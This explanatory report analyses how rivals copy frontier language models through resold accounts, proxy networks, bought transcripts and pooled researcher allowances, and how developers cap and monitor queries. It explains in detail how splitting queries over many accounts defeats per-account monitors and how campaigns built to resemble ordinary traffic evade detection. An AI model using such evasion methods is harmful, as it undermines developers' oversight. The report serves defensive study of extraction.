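Some resold accounts belong to genuine customers. *Who Are the Token Brokers?* (Lenhard, 2026) describes brokers who buy unused credits from startups and resell them. One broker claimed to have an account that could spend $100,000 a day, enough to pay for a million queries a day at ten cents each, though a seller has reason to exaggerate. If the credits were for Anthropic's models, the account would reach the Scale tier's monthly cap in two days, so it would need an individually arranged limit. But large customers do have such limits, and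 checking a real startup's identity wouldn't reveal that it resells its unused credits.

### Shared subscriptions

A flat-price subscription gives one subscriber a usage allowance for a monthly fee. Most subscribers probably use only part of it, and the developer can set the fee accordingly. If a typical subscriber uses a tenth of the allowance, ten people can share one subscription without exceeding the cap, and the developer supplies ten times the usage it expected for the fee.

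The NSA, CISA and FBI say that Chinese companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them across teams of developers, mainly to save money. Subscriptions are also resold. IBTimes UK's *Turns Out There's a Huge Black Market for Claude AI Tokens* relies largely on forum posts for its evidence of resold Claude Max subscriptions, though Qian's research supports the general account.

The cap still limits each subscription to its allowance, however many people use it, but the developer can no longer link a subscription to one person. This makes little difference to copying when a team works for one employer, because the employer collects all the answers anyway, and with 50 subscriptions it has 50 allowances. Resale is more of a problem because a copier can buy a small share of many subscriptions whose other users have nothing to do with copying.

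### Companies that relay their customers' requests

According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned the answers as if their own models had written them. Moonshot's customers thought they were using its Kimi model. DeepSeek picked out people who used its models through coding tools such as Claude Code and OpenCode, then relayed requests from some of them. These customers did not know they were using Claude. Moonshot and DeepSeek knew who the customers were and could set their own limits for them, while Anthropic's cap applied to the accounts that relayed the requests.

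A copier that relays customers' requests gets varied, realistic prompts as well as extra queries, and the customers may even pay for the answers. Moonshot saved at least some of these conversations and built a pipeline to extract training data from them.

Xiaomi obtained its prompts in a similar way but did not deceive customers about which model had answered. It saved their conversations with its own MiMo models and later replayed them through Claude. Most of the distillation began just as a free trial of MiMo was ending, so Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi extended the trial to collect more conversations. The timing fits that explanation, but companies also commonly use free trials to launch models.

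The content of the relayed requests is better evidence. Anthropic found live credentials for a Russian government database among DeepSeek's requests, and internal code from major Chinese companies among Moonshot's. It's hard to see why the users would knowingly have sent such material to an American company. But outsiders can't inspect the requests, so they have to take Anthropic's word for their contents.

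### Why bans do less against resellers

Anthropic's February report calls the proxies' networks of fraudulent accounts "hydra clusters". The proxies replace banned accounts and spread traffic across Anthropic's own API and third-party cloud platforms. Anthropic says the operator of the network with more than 20,000 accounts mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests to make detection harder.

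Suppose each of 20,000 accounts sends 100 queries a day, and a copier buys a tenth of the network's capacity. The copier gets 200,000 of the network's 2 million daily queries and has a million answers after five days. If the proxy spreads the load evenly, each account sends ten queries a day for the copier and 90 for other people, so a cap of 100 doesn't limit the copier. If the developer lowers the cap to 50, the proxy can still give the copier 200,000 queries a day by allocating it a fifth of the remaining capacity and making other customers wait.

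Those other customers also help pay for the accounts and keep the network in business when the copier doesn't need it. This copier pays about a tenth of the identity cost, whereas an operator who copies a model through their own Sybil accounts pays all of it.

A single account can also serve many people. Anthropic's September report describes one that looked like a researcher's because someone had used it to draft a grant application about orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. In fact, a reseller was using the account to relay messages for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. A cap of 100 queries a day would have stopped the account on its first day, but the reseller could have spread the same traffic over more accounts.

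High volume doesn't prove that anyone is copying the model, either. The studio behind the fake dating apps also used Chinese resellers and generated about 2.36 million messages in two weeks, or nearly 170,000 a day. That is more than the average daily traffic Anthropic attributed to Xiaomi, but Anthropic did not report that any of it was for training a competing model.

One pool of accounts can also carry several laboratories' traffic. Accounts in Alibaba's pools, for example, forwarded requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. A developer that finds such a pool can't assume that all its queries come from one copier. It may still want to ban every account, since all of them break its rules, but each laboratory can then move its traffic elsewhere, as Alibaba did. The NSA, CISA and FBI describe companies that switch automatically between routes when a developer blocks them.

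The right remedy depends partly on whether the laboratories built these networks. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that in an April 2026 memo, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused mostly Chinese actors of using proxy accounts to evade detection. Writing in ChinaTalk, Qian objects that this memo and Anthropic's February report misread the proxies as a tool that a few laboratories designed for distillation. Qian describes laboratories as only some of the customers in a much larger market. If so, the network would remain available to other laboratories even if one stopped copying. Suspending one proxy would also leave its suppliers and customers in place, and Qian expects them to find a replacement quickly.

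### The trade in transcripts

A laboratory can also buy conversations that other people have already had. It then sends no queries of its own for the developer to cap. The laboratory can obtain these conversations even if the developer counted every query against the right account and every account stayed within its limit.

Anthropic says SenseTime trained on transcripts of Claude conversations it bought from data vendors. The users had reached Claude through third-party applications or routing services, which logged the conversations and sold them. Some of those users may have been ordinary customers using what looked like normal products. Anthropic doesn't name the vendors or give the number of conversations.

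Even a small reseller could collect a large set of transcripts. Okta found that Poison Claude had 881 users, 872 of them active. If each active user sent 50 queries a day, the service would handle 43,600 a day and reach a million in 23 days. Each user would stay well below a daily cap of 500 queries per person, and customers' payments would cover at least part of the cost. Okta warns that the operator of such a service can see every prompt and could leak or sell the data, but this warning is not evidence that Poison Claude does so.

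The seller can also sell the same transcripts more than once. If five laboratories each buy the same set of a million conversations, they receive five million answers between them, although the developer has counted only a million. The formula for the number of identities, k = N/(cT), applies only when every answer a copier wants requires a new query, whereas a laboratory that buys existing transcripts needs no new identities.

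MiniMax seems to have set up its own reseller. Anthropic says MiniMax runs a proxy service through a shell company that doesn't disclose the connection. The service offers only Anthropic and OpenAI models, and none of MiniMax's own, so Anthropic infers that MiniMax created it to harvest conversations for training. That inference is weaker than it looks, because customers in China can use Chinese models without a proxy, and a reseller interested only in profit might also offer only American ones. MiniMax would have reason to harvest the conversations, but owning the proxy doesn't show what it does with the logs.

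How common the trade is remains unclear. According to IBTimes UK, Qian treated the systematic harvesting and sale of logs as unconfirmed, although Chinese developers claimed that at least some proxies collected them. Anthropic's September report names a buyer, but outsiders have little other evidence.

A buyer of transcripts can't choose the prompts and may get thousands of conversations about tasks the buyer's model already handles well. Claude also now summarises its internal reasoning before it responds, which Anthropic says makes stolen transcripts less useful for training. Raw transcripts also need cleaning. Zhipu used Claude for this, and Anthropic says cleaning accounted for most of Zhipu's queries over ten days in June. A query cap can slow a buyer who cleans transcripts this way, but the buyer could use another model instead, though it might not do the job as well.

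### Whether the answers come from the right model

A reseller that promises an expensive model can save money by answering with a cheap one. *Real Money, Fake Models* tested how often this happens among shadow APIs, its term for unofficial services that sell access to closed models through their own credentials and don't disclose where requests go.

The researchers began with 2,113 papers with published code from two AI conferences in 2024. They found 92 projects that used language models through an API, 21 of which used at least one shadow API. They then searched GitHub for the addresses of those shadow APIs and identified 17 services that appeared in 187 papers. They tested eight models on each of three popular services, for a total of 24 endpoints, where an endpoint is one model offered by one service.

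Their main test, a fingerprinting method called LLMmap, sends carefully chosen queries and compares the answers with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 endpoints failed because their answers matched a different model from the one advertised. At two services, the model sold as GPT-5 most closely resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model. Another three endpoints matched the right model but differed substantially from the official version. In a controlled trial with models the researchers ran themselves, LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of honest endpoints and missed 5% of substitutions.

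The 45.83% failure rate shouldn't be read as a rate of fraud. In four of the 11 failures, the closest match was a larger or newer model from the same company, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5 mini. A dishonest seller has no obvious reason to supply a more expensive model, so careless routing or an error in the test seems more likely. In the other seven, the match was a cheaper, older or less capable model. None of the 24 endpoints was advertised as Claude, so the audit also doesn't measure how often Claude resellers cheat.

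Passing the fingerprint test doesn't guarantee good answers. LLMmap identified Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three services, but Gemini's accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, fell from 83.82% through Google's official API to about 37% through the resellers. The researchers couldn't establish why. Whatever the cause, anyone who trains a student model on the resold answers also trains it on the wrong ones.

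Suppose seven in 24 answers come from a weaker model, the same proportion as among the endpoints. A copier would need about 1.41 million answers to get a million genuine ones, and would also have to find and discard the rest, which is difficult with query access alone. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), an earlier paper on auditing model substitution, notes that users usually see only text and sometimes limited technical data. It also considers sellers who substitute at random or supply the advertised model only when they recognise a test.

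Substitution therefore makes resold answers less reliable as training data, but probably not enough to deter a serious laboratory. An extra 41% is a small surcharge when access costs a tenth of the official price. Laboratories also know how to test models, and the NSA, CISA and FBI report that the Chinese companies use sophisticated quality checks to detect developers' countermeasures. Testing is harder for a buyer of transcripts, who can't use LLMmap because it needs to send its own queries. The buyer could instead send a sample of the prompts to the real model and compare the answers. This would require some access of their own, but only for a few hundred queries, which would fit under almost any cap.

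### What the remedies need from the reseller

Official terms generally ban the resale of API keys, according to *Real Money, Fake Models*. A ban works if the reseller has a name, assets and a business to lose, as a cloud company does. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17 services in the audit, and only one service had a valid corporate registration. The worst a developer can do to the others under the contract is close their accounts, which they already expect.

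Contracts could do more about transcripts. Some of SenseTime's material came from applications and routing services, and if these had legitimate accounts, the developer could enforce a contractual ban on selling logs. But it would first have to find out about the sale, which is difficult because a seller can remove the account details from a transcript before passing it on, and the developer may never see the copy.

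Another option is for the reseller to attach an end-user identifier to every request, a code that stays the same for each customer, so that the developer can count queries per customer without learning anyone's name. This can work if the reseller is honest and has good sign-up checks, but a dishonest reseller can invent customers. A copier who would otherwise need 67 accounts then needs 67 codes, which the reseller can generate for free, so the identity cost per query is zero. If the developer gives the reseller a larger allowance because it appears to have more customers, the identifiers make copying easier than a plain cap on the reseller's account would.

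Even honest resellers have to recognise when one person signs up under two names. If they ask only for an email address, the Sybil problem remains, because a copier can open many accounts with a reseller instead of with the developer. Resellers also have to agree on one code for each customer, because otherwise a copier can join 67 resellers under their real name and get a full allowance from each. Shared codes would let the developer add up the copier's queries, but they would also let it track customers across services, which privacy-minded users may not accept. Resellers might also object, since the developer competes with them for customers.

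The reseller could apply the cap to each end user itself, without sending identifiers to the developer. The developer would then have to trust the reseller's counting or inspect its records. A ceiling on the reseller's total traffic limits the damage if that trust is misplaced, but not by much for a large reseller. The routing service with 10,000 customers needs 200,000 queries a day to serve them legitimately. If it secretly gave all of those queries to one copier, the copier would have a million answers in five days. Proxy services have no reason to report their best customers, so per-user caps are most useful with authorised resellers, whose contracts can require audits and penalties.

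Action against resellers doesn't require their cooperation, but someone has to find them and have power over them or over a company they rely on. Feldman thinks the US government has the tools to pursue them. Uren is more pessimistic and expects America to lose to the distillation ecosystem. The Poison Claude case partly supports both views. After Okta reported the service, the internet company Cloudflare put a phishing warning in front of its main website but appears to have declined to act against the address that handled customers' requests, according to The Hacker News.

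China could do more against proxies, since those operating there need Chinese customers and payment services. ChinaTalk explains that AI services are illegal in China unless they register and pass a security assessment, but that most proxies skip this without punishment and the government currently has little motivation to block access to American models. The risk of punishment grows with the size of the business. This may keep individual proxies small, but it also favours a market of many resellers, which American authorities would have to pursue one at a time.

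## Vetted researchers who combine their allowances

Suppose a programme approves 67 researchers, checks each one's employer and study plan, and allows each of them 15,000 answers. If they copy all their answers into one shared folder, each of them can use just over a million. Nobody has lied on an application or exceeded the cap. Better identity checks wouldn't help, because they would only confirm that the programme has 67 real participants.

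Better checks can help with impostors, who are a separate problem. Anthropic strengthened verification for the educational, security research and startup pathways that fraudsters had exploited most, but it didn't say how many fraudulent accounts came through each.

None of the campaigns that Anthropic and the US security agencies have disclosed involved genuine researchers pooling their allowances to copy a model, so for now this route is hypothetical. But the lack of cases is weak evidence that it never happens, because sending a colleague a file of answers leaves no trace in the developer's logs.

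### Four kinds of pooling

The most ordinary kind of pooling is a team sharing data for one study. If eight researchers each collect 15,000 answers to measure how often a model gives dangerous medical advice, they need to analyse all 120,000 together. A programme would want to allow this, since a ban on sharing would leave each researcher with an eighth of the data.

Separate groups may also publish the answers behind their papers so that others can check the results, and a third party can then merge them. If 40 groups publish 25,000 answers each, the merged set contains a million. The groups don't need to know each other, and the third party doesn't need to apply to the programme. A programme would still want to allow publication, because safety findings are much less useful if nobody can check them, but it might limit how many raw answers each group releases. A merged set would probably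 be poor training data for a broad copy of the model, since answers collected to study refusals or medical advice cover a narrow range of tasks.

A laboratory can also accumulate answers over successive studies, without sharing between groups. At 15,000 answers per study, it passes 500,000 with its 34th study. The programme would want to approve good follow-up studies, but it would have to count the answers the laboratory already holds. It could perhaps stop counting answers from models that the developer has since replaced, because they are less useful for copying the latest one.

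Deliberate collusion to copy the model is the only kind of pooling that a programme would want to forbid outright, but it can look the same as teamwork to the developer. In both cases, the same people may send the same number of queries, and what differs is how they plan to use the answers. Those plans may also change after the study ends. Pooling is a risk even when every researcher is honest, because an intruder who breaks into a team's shared drive gets all the pooled answers.

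### A cap that allows for cooperation

If a programme can't forbid sharing, it can set each person's cap low enough that sharing is safe. Let θ be the number of answers beyond which the developer considers a collection unsafe, and t the largest number of people who might cooperate. The programme is collusion-resistant if no t participants can collect more than θ answers between them. With equal caps, each person may have at most

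c = θ / t,

because t people with θ/t answers each have θ in total. If the caps differ, the sum of the t largest must not exceed θ. In both cases the cap has to be a lifetime budget.

The table below uses an assumed θ of 500,000. It shows how much the rule hinders an honest researcher who is looking for a harmful behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 answers. The chance of missing the behaviour in c answers is (1 − 1/10,000)^c.

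| People who might cooperate (t) | Answers per person (θ/t) | Expected sightings of the behaviour | Chance of never seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500,000 | 50 | practically zero |
| 5 | 100,000 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 40 | 12,500 | 1.25 | 29% |
| 200 | 2,500 | 0.25 | 78% |

With an allowance of 100,000 queries, the researcher can do the study, although ten examples are few for working out what triggers the behaviour. With 12,500, they have more than a one in four chance of wrongly concluding that the model never does it. The smaller allowance would create this risk even if nobody in the programme ever intended to pool allowances.

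A low cap also gives honest researchers a reason to pool. At t = 40, a team of eight has 100,000 answers and can do the study that a lone researcher can't. A programme that set the cap at θ/t and also banned sharing would leave honest researchers with small allowances and no way to combine them, and the ban would add protection only against groups larger than t.

The rule depends on an accurate estimate of t. A programme with 200 participants and t = 40 releases up to 2.5 million answers, and a group of 41 can exceed θ. If everyone publishes their raw answers, a third party can merge all 200 sets, so t has to be 200 and the cap falls to 2,500. Successive studies also increase t, because it depends on the number of allowances rather than the number of people. If five people may each run three studies, they have 15 allowances, and each study can have only about 33,000 answers.

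### How much overlap helps

Pooled answers often repeat each other, especially when researchers run the same standard tests. If r is the share of the pool that duplicates something already in it, t people with c answers each have only tc(1 − r) different ones, and the cap can rise to

c = θ / (t(1 − r)).

For t = 40, an overlap of 20% raises the cap from 12,500 to 15,625, and an overlap of 50% doubles it to 25,000. But people who intend to copy the model can divide the prompts among themselves and avoid most of the overlap, so the duplication a programme observes among honest researchers is weak evidence of how much there would be among colluders.

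In 2017, Kesarwani and colleagues described a monitor that looks for the best-informed group of users. Their simulation provides early evidence of how knowledge grows when users combine their queries. Ten simulated users simultaneously tried to copy a decision tree using the same rule-finding algorithm. After 1,000 queries each, a single user had an "extraction status" of 28%, three users together had 51%, and five had 69%.

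Extraction status measures how much of the tree's input space the users have covered. A decision tree tests an input's features one after another (for example, whether a person's income exceeds some amount) until it reaches a leaf that gives the answer. With numerical features, each leaf corresponds to a box in the space of possible inputs. For each user and leaf, the monitor records the lowest and highest value the user has queried for every feature, and these ranges define a smaller box inside the leaf's box. For each class of answer, it adds up the volumes of the smaller boxes and divides by the total volume of that class. It then averages the results, giving more weight to classes that were common in the training data. This method counts everything between a user's outermost queries as covered, but Kesarwani and colleagues found that it roughly tracked how often a copied tree agreed with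 the original on test data.

Five users together covered only about two and a half times as much of the space as one user. Coverage could not have grown fivefold, because five times 28% is 140%, but overlap slowed the growth further. If each user had covered a random 28% of the space, three would have reached 63% and five 81%, so the simulated users overlapped more than chance would predict. That makes sense if they all ran the same search on the same tree, whereas real colluders could assign each person a different part of it.

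A developer would be wrong to treat five researchers as two and a half on this basis and allow each of them about 203,000 answers instead of 100,000. Some of the slowdown comes from diminishing returns, since later queries add less information, whoever sends them. The developer already allowed for this in choosing θ, which is a number of answers collected in one place. Only duplicates justify a higher cap, and we can't infer from a result for small decision trees how many there would be among the prompts people send to a language model, so the safe assumption is r = 0.

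Few defences analyse groups of accounts. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) still describes most deployed defences as analysing one account at a time, nine years after *Model Extraction Warning* appeared.

### Privacy budgets for several analysts

Data privacy researchers have a well-developed theory of a closely related problem, in which an organisation wants outsiders to learn general facts from a database without learning about any one person in it. Removing names isn't enough. *LinkedIn's Audience Engagements API* (Rogers, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an advertiser who asks which articles are popular among CEOs in India, then asks the same about CEOs in India or at LinkedIn. The difference between the two results can reveal what one person, LinkedIn's CEO, reads.

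Differential privacy guards against this by adding random noise to the results. A procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases x and x′ that differ in one person's record and any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S].

The number ε is the privacy loss. At ε = 0.1, one person's record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most 1.105. A smaller ε gives more privacy but requires more noise, which makes the results less accurate.

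Noise provides little protection if an analyst can ask the same question many times and average the results. *PSI (Ψ)* (Gaboardi, Honaker and colleagues, 2016), which describes a system for sharing sensitive research data, gives the basic rule that procedures with privacy losses ε₁ to εₖ have a combined loss of at most ε₁ + … + εₖ. An organisation can therefore set a total privacy budget and stop answering when the analysts have used it up.

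The losses add up in the same way when several people share their results. In *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems*, Kifer, Messing and colleagues (2020) consider a statistical test for whether someone's data is in the database. If the test gives a false positive 5% of the time, then at ε = 0.5 it can correctly detect someone's data at most about 8% of the time. At ε = 3 that limit reaches 100%, so the guarantee is nearly worthless. Six research groups that each stay within a budget of 0.5 can reach ε = 3 by sharing their results.

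Kifer and colleagues advised on a plan to give social scientists access to Facebook data, so they faced much the same choice as an AI developer with a research programme. They compare a single budget for everyone with a separate budget for each group. A single budget protects people even if all the users collude, but many groups with different purposes would exhaust it quickly. Separate budgets allow more research, but the guarantee depends on the groups not sharing, so Kifer and colleagues suggest a contract that forbids it.

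LinkedIn gives each marketing analyst a separate budget that refreshes every month. Rogers and colleagues say they assume analysts don't collude, because sharing would essentially multiply the budgets. This assumption lets LinkedIn set limits that few people notice. For example, a budget of 30 calls for one type of query would leave more than 95% of users unaffected, but ten analysts who shared their results would have 300 calls. Rogers and colleagues mention a stricter variant in which all analysts at one company share a budget. LinkedIn stops colluders from averaging away the noise by giving everyone who asks the same question on the same day the same noisy result, but colluders can still divide different questions among themselves.

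Zhang and He (2023), in *DProvDB*, describe a database system that tracks each analyst's privacy loss separately. They assume that laws or regulations forbid analysts to share results, but they also give a bound in case some do. If at most t analysts collude, their combined privacy loss is no more than the sum of the t largest budgets. This is the same rule as for unequal caps, applied to privacy loss instead of answers.

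*DProvDB* can do better than this sum when analysts ask about the same data. It creates one noisy summary of the data and adds further noise to each analyst's copy, so analysts who combine their copies can't learn more than the original summary contained. *Multi-tier Differential Private Query Release* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds this into its definition of collusion resistance, under which no group may incur a greater privacy loss than the largest budget of any one member. Five colluding analysts with budgets of 0.5 each would then have a combined limit of 0.5 instead of 2.5. *Private Lossless Multiple Release* (2025) pursues a similar goal and gives the example of a patient who trusts the local hospital more than national ones but suspects that the hospitals share data.

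A model developer can't easily achieve the same thing. The analysts receive versions of one number, blurred to different degrees, so a second version need not add any information. But when forty researchers send different prompts to a language model, each answer can add something new to the data used to train a copy. Reusing random seeds across accounts, as Diao and colleagues propose, comes closest, but a developer should generally assume that individual allowances add up when researchers pool their answers.

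The combined allowance may in effect be slightly more than the sum of the individual ones. *Cookie Monster* (2024), which describes a system for measuring the effect of online advertising, proves that colluding companies' budgets add up, but in general each budget counts double because the companies can use one another's public information to design their queries. Researchers who compare notes might similarly choose better prompts than they would alone, although the factor of two is specific to that system.

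*Big Bird* (2025), which also deals with advertising, identifies a risk in shared limits. A company whose query is refused learns that others have used up the limit, and they may have done so only because an earlier result was high, so the company can infer something about the data from the refusal. This risk matters less when the concern is model copying, since a researcher who hits a shared limit learns only that colleagues have used it up.

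Zhang and He also suggest a way to plan for collusion without reducing analysts' allowances as much. The administrator links any two analysts who might share results, then gives each separate cluster of linked analysts the whole budget. Ten laboratories that never share results with each other could each have 500,000 answers, and none would exceed θ even though the programme released five million in total. But researchers often write papers with people at other institutions, and each collaboration joins two clusters. If the laboratories publish their raw answers, all ten effectively become one cluster.

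### What researcher programmes say about sharing

OpenAI's *Early Access Terms* (2024) applied to safety researchers who wanted to test unreleased models such as o3-mini. The terms banned participants from sharing their access rights, distilling OpenAI's models or training a model on the outputs. These bans covered deliberate collusion to copy a model, but the terms had no specific rule about sharing outputs with colleagues, publishing them or keeping them for the next study.

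For models already on sale, OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program application* offers up to $1,000 in credits for 12 months and asks applicants to read OpenAI's *Sharing & publication policy*. The policy, whose suggested wording still refers to GPT-3, welcomes research publications and doesn't limit how many answers they may include. It asks people who post answers on social media to review each one manually. That would be impractical for a data set of 25,000 answers, but the section on research doesn't repeat this request.

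Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026) also describes grants of $1,000 in credits. At ten cents per query, one grant buys 10,000 answers, close to the cap for t = 40, and 50 grants would buy 500,000. Researchers can pay for more, so the grant subsidises their queries without capping them. Anthropic recommends that a research programme with many members open a single account and distribute the credits among them. A single account makes it easy to count a team's queries together, but Anthropic recommends it for managing collaborators, monitoring usage and complying with its policies, and doesn't mention copying.

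Other Anthropic offers also treat a group as the customer. Under the *Claude Team plan for scientists* (2026), a verified lead researcher can add members of their laboratory to a plan with up to 25 seats. Each laboratory may have only one plan, and creating multiple accounts to get more discounted seats counts as abuse. This rule protects the discount, since members can still pay for extra usage, and it doesn't address what laboratories do with the model's answers. Through its AI for Science Program, Anthropic awards credits to teams as well as individuals and places the credits in the organisation's account. That program also has no specific rule on sharing outputs.

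Programmes that offer riskier access have more room to negotiate terms. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* gives a less restricted version of its services to vetted institutions that have service agreements with OpenAI. Such an agreement could require an institution to keep raw answers internal or to limit how many its researchers publish. Without such a limit, a ban on training does little about published answers, because the person who merges them never agreed to the programme's terms.

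## Detecting accounts that act together

If a developer can link accounts, meaning infer that they belong to one operator or serve one purpose, it can add up their queries and apply one cap to all of them. Linking helps mainly against Sybil accounts and, to some extent, proxy services. Vetted researchers who pool their answers afterwards may have had nothing in common while using the model, so there may be no pattern to find.

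### Why splitting the work hides it

PRADA, an early detector that judges one account at a time, measures how far apart the account's queries are and raises an alarm if the distances don't follow a bell curve. In *FlowGuard*, Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) tested it on an image classifier, with 200 queries from each of two copying methods. PRADA caught 83 to 84% of the queries when one client sent them all, and none when they were split among 100 clients. Any split weakens the signal, but this case is extreme because each client sent only two queries, leaving one distance to examine.

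*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, an October 2026 preprint by the independent researcher Snigdha Chandan Khilar, shows how quickly this happens. Let S measure how concentrated a set of queries is on particular topics, so that independent queries from ordinary traffic score 1. If an operator splits a campaign with score S at random over K accounts, each account scores about

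1 + (S − 1)/K.

In Khilar's simulations with an image classifier, copying campaigns scored 26 to 30. If 100 accounts share a campaign with a score of 26, each one scores only 1.25, close to an ordinary user's score. The other 24.75 comes from similarities between accounts, which a monitor that judges accounts separately never calculates.

Per-account detectors can still make copying more expensive. Khilar cites a detector called SEAT that forced attackers to use 3.8 to 16 times as many accounts. At the US price of a phone check, this would raise the cost of the accounts for 16 million queries from $4,160 to between about $15,800 and $66,600, which is still small compared with the price of the queries.

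### Linking by payment, network and timing

Developers can use metadata, the information they record about a request apart from its text, to find accounts that may share an owner. These accounts might use the same bank card or network address, start and stop at the same times, or become active just after the developer bans others. Khilar notes that bot and fraud detectors have long used timing to find accounts that act together, and other researchers have linked replacement accounts to banned ones.

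Metadata can also link accounts that act independently. Students at one university may share a network address, and employees may share a company card. Metadata can miss coordinated accounts too, because a determined operator can avoid leaving traces that connect them.

When someone copies a model through a proxy service, metadata may show who runs the accounts but not who is doing the copying. The developer has to look at the queries to tell the copier from the proxy's other customers.

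Anthropic uses both kinds of evidence and attributes whole networks instead of judging each account separately. In February it relied on metadata, but it linked the accounts in Alibaba's campaign because they all used one fixed prompt, according to Khilar's description of the September report. If an operator moves to new accounts after a ban but keeps the prompt, the developer can recognise those accounts too. But a prompt is easy to change, and an operator who reads the report will know to change it.

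The joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI recommends that developers look at usage ratios, such as how much text an account receives for every word it sends. This ratio might be much higher for a copier's accounts than for ordinary ones. A copier can halve each account's query count by doubling the number of accounts, but that doesn't change the ratio. Many honest customers also send short requests for long answers, so an unusual ratio justifies a closer look but not a ban.

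The agencies also advise companies to share signals with each other. This matters most when a campaign uses several hosts for the same model. If one company finds a fraudulent card or a fixed prompt, the others could use it to find accounts they had missed. Anthropic says it shared intelligence from its September cases with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate", but outsiders can't easily judge how much this helped.

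### Linking by what the accounts ask

The simplest way to use content is to ignore accounts and examine all the traffic together. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, convert each query into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. They then compare a batch of new queries with a batch of past ones:

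MMD² = (average similarity among past queries) + (average similarity among new queries) − 2 × (average similarity between past and new).

The result is about zero if both batches come from the same kind of traffic, and it grows as they diverge. To set the alarm threshold, the developer compares ordinary batches with each other and picks a value that exceeds nearly all the results.

With batches of 1,500 queries, the method flagged every batch in which at least a quarter of the queries came from a copier. It flagged 93.7% of batches when the copier's share was a tenth and 59% when it was a twentieth, or 75 queries. It wrongly flagged only 0.3% of ordinary batches.

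Khilar tried the same approach on real chat logs and got much worse results. It caught a campaign of maths queries in 60% of weeks, and 11.6% of ordinary batches set off a false alarm, against a target of 1%.

The difference is probably because Liu and colleagues randomly split each set of ordinary queries into calibration and test sets, so their ordinary traffic never changed. Real users' questions change from week to week. An alarm for a whole batch also doesn't show the developer which accounts to investigate.

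Khilar's own monitor looks for groups of accounts. It works on one week of traffic at a time, in five steps:

1. It converts every query into an embedding and summarises each account's queries in a "fingerprint" of the topics it covers.
2. It adjusts the fingerprints for the traffic of the previous four weeks, so that an account doesn't stand out merely for asking about popular topics.
3. It calculates how similarly each pair of accounts deviates from that traffic. If each row of a matrix Y is one account's fingerprint and r is the fingerprint's length, these similarities are the entries of C = YYᵀ/r.
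4. It picks out the accounts that contribute most to the strongest shared pattern in C (its top eigenvector) and scores how concentrated their combined queries are.
5. It raises an alarm if the score is higher than in about 99% of past samples of ordinary traffic.

The diagonal of C measures how unusual each account is on its own, so one account that asks only about chemistry homework can dominate the pattern. A "hollowed" version of the monitor removes the diagonal and scales all accounts to the same size. The result then depends on whether accounts deviate in the same direction, regardless of how far each one deviates. A third version scores up to 20 groups instead of one.

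### Ordinary groups set the threshold

Detection is difficult mainly because ordinary users also act alike. Hundreds of students may ask about the same homework problem, and a company may send nearly identical requests from several accounts. A monitor that looks for the most coordinated group will always find one, so it can catch a campaign only if the campaign is more coordinated than any group of ordinary users that week.

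Khilar's benign-coordination barrier is the score that the top-scoring ordinary group exceeds in only a share α of weeks, where α is the share of weeks in which the developer accepts false alarms. The barrier depends only on the developer's honest customers, so the developer can measure it without having seen a campaign.

In a simulation with artificial users, groups of ten ordinary accounts that sent half their queries about one narrow subject scored 83 to 159, while the copying campaigns scored 26 to 30. One such group in a population of 100 accounts was enough to prevent these scores from detecting any of the campaigns.

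There is also a limit that no monitor of queries can overcome. Suppose a group of honest users whose queries follow exactly the same pattern as the campaign's appears in a share π of weeks. Then any test with a false-alarm rate of at most α catches the campaign with a probability of at most

α/π.

If an honest group that the developer can't distinguish from the campaign appears one week in five, and the developer tolerates false alarms in 1% of weeks, it can catch the campaign at most 5% of the time. Catching the campaign more often would require flagging the honest group more often too.

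If the campaign differs even slightly from ordinary traffic, the developer can catch it by accumulating evidence. The average wait is about

ln(1/α)/D weeks,

where D measures how differently the weekly scores are distributed with and without the campaign. For α = 1%, the wait is about nine weeks at D = 0.5 and 92 weeks at D = 0.05. A copier might well have finished by then.

### What the monitor caught

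Khilar used WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and treated each hashed (scrambled) IP address as an account. Khilar designed the monitor using about a million messages from April 2023 to April 2024, then ran it once, without changing it, on 17 later weeks of data from May to September 2024.

In each test, 50 colluding accounts replaced ordinary ones. Each one sent about as many queries as a typical user, and together they sent about 1,640 a week. The table gives the share of tests in which each version of the monitor detected the colluding accounts in the held-back weeks.

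| What the accounts sent | Basic version | Hollowed version | Up to 20 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems from a training set | 86% | 100% | 97% |
| Real users' queries, drawn at random | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| A maths benchmark, from ten accounts | 87% | 100% | 97% |
| A maths benchmark, from three accounts | 88% | 34% | 93% |
| Ordinary traffic only (false alarms) | 1.8% | 1.9% | 1.9% |

The monitor therefore caught 86 to 100% of naive campaigns, which made no attempt to blend in. Monitors that judge one account at a time caught at most 1%, although Khilar tested them only on the weeks used for design.

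The 86 to 100% figure covers only maths problems. In the design weeks, the basic version caught 93% of maths campaigns and 62% of coding campaigns, but only 1% of campaigns that used Alpaca, a set of instructions on many subjects. Someone who wants a broad copy of a model would probably send queries more like Alpaca's.

Khilar also built campaigns that resembled ordinary traffic closely enough to evade every detector, then measured how much they would help someone copy the model. The copy was trained from a model with 360 million parameters that, before training, solved 3.5% of the problems in GSM8K, a test of school maths. Training on 3,000 answers from a detectable campaign raised its score by 10.4 percentage points. The best undetected campaign raised it by 4.4 points, or 42% as much, and another raised it by only 2.2 points.

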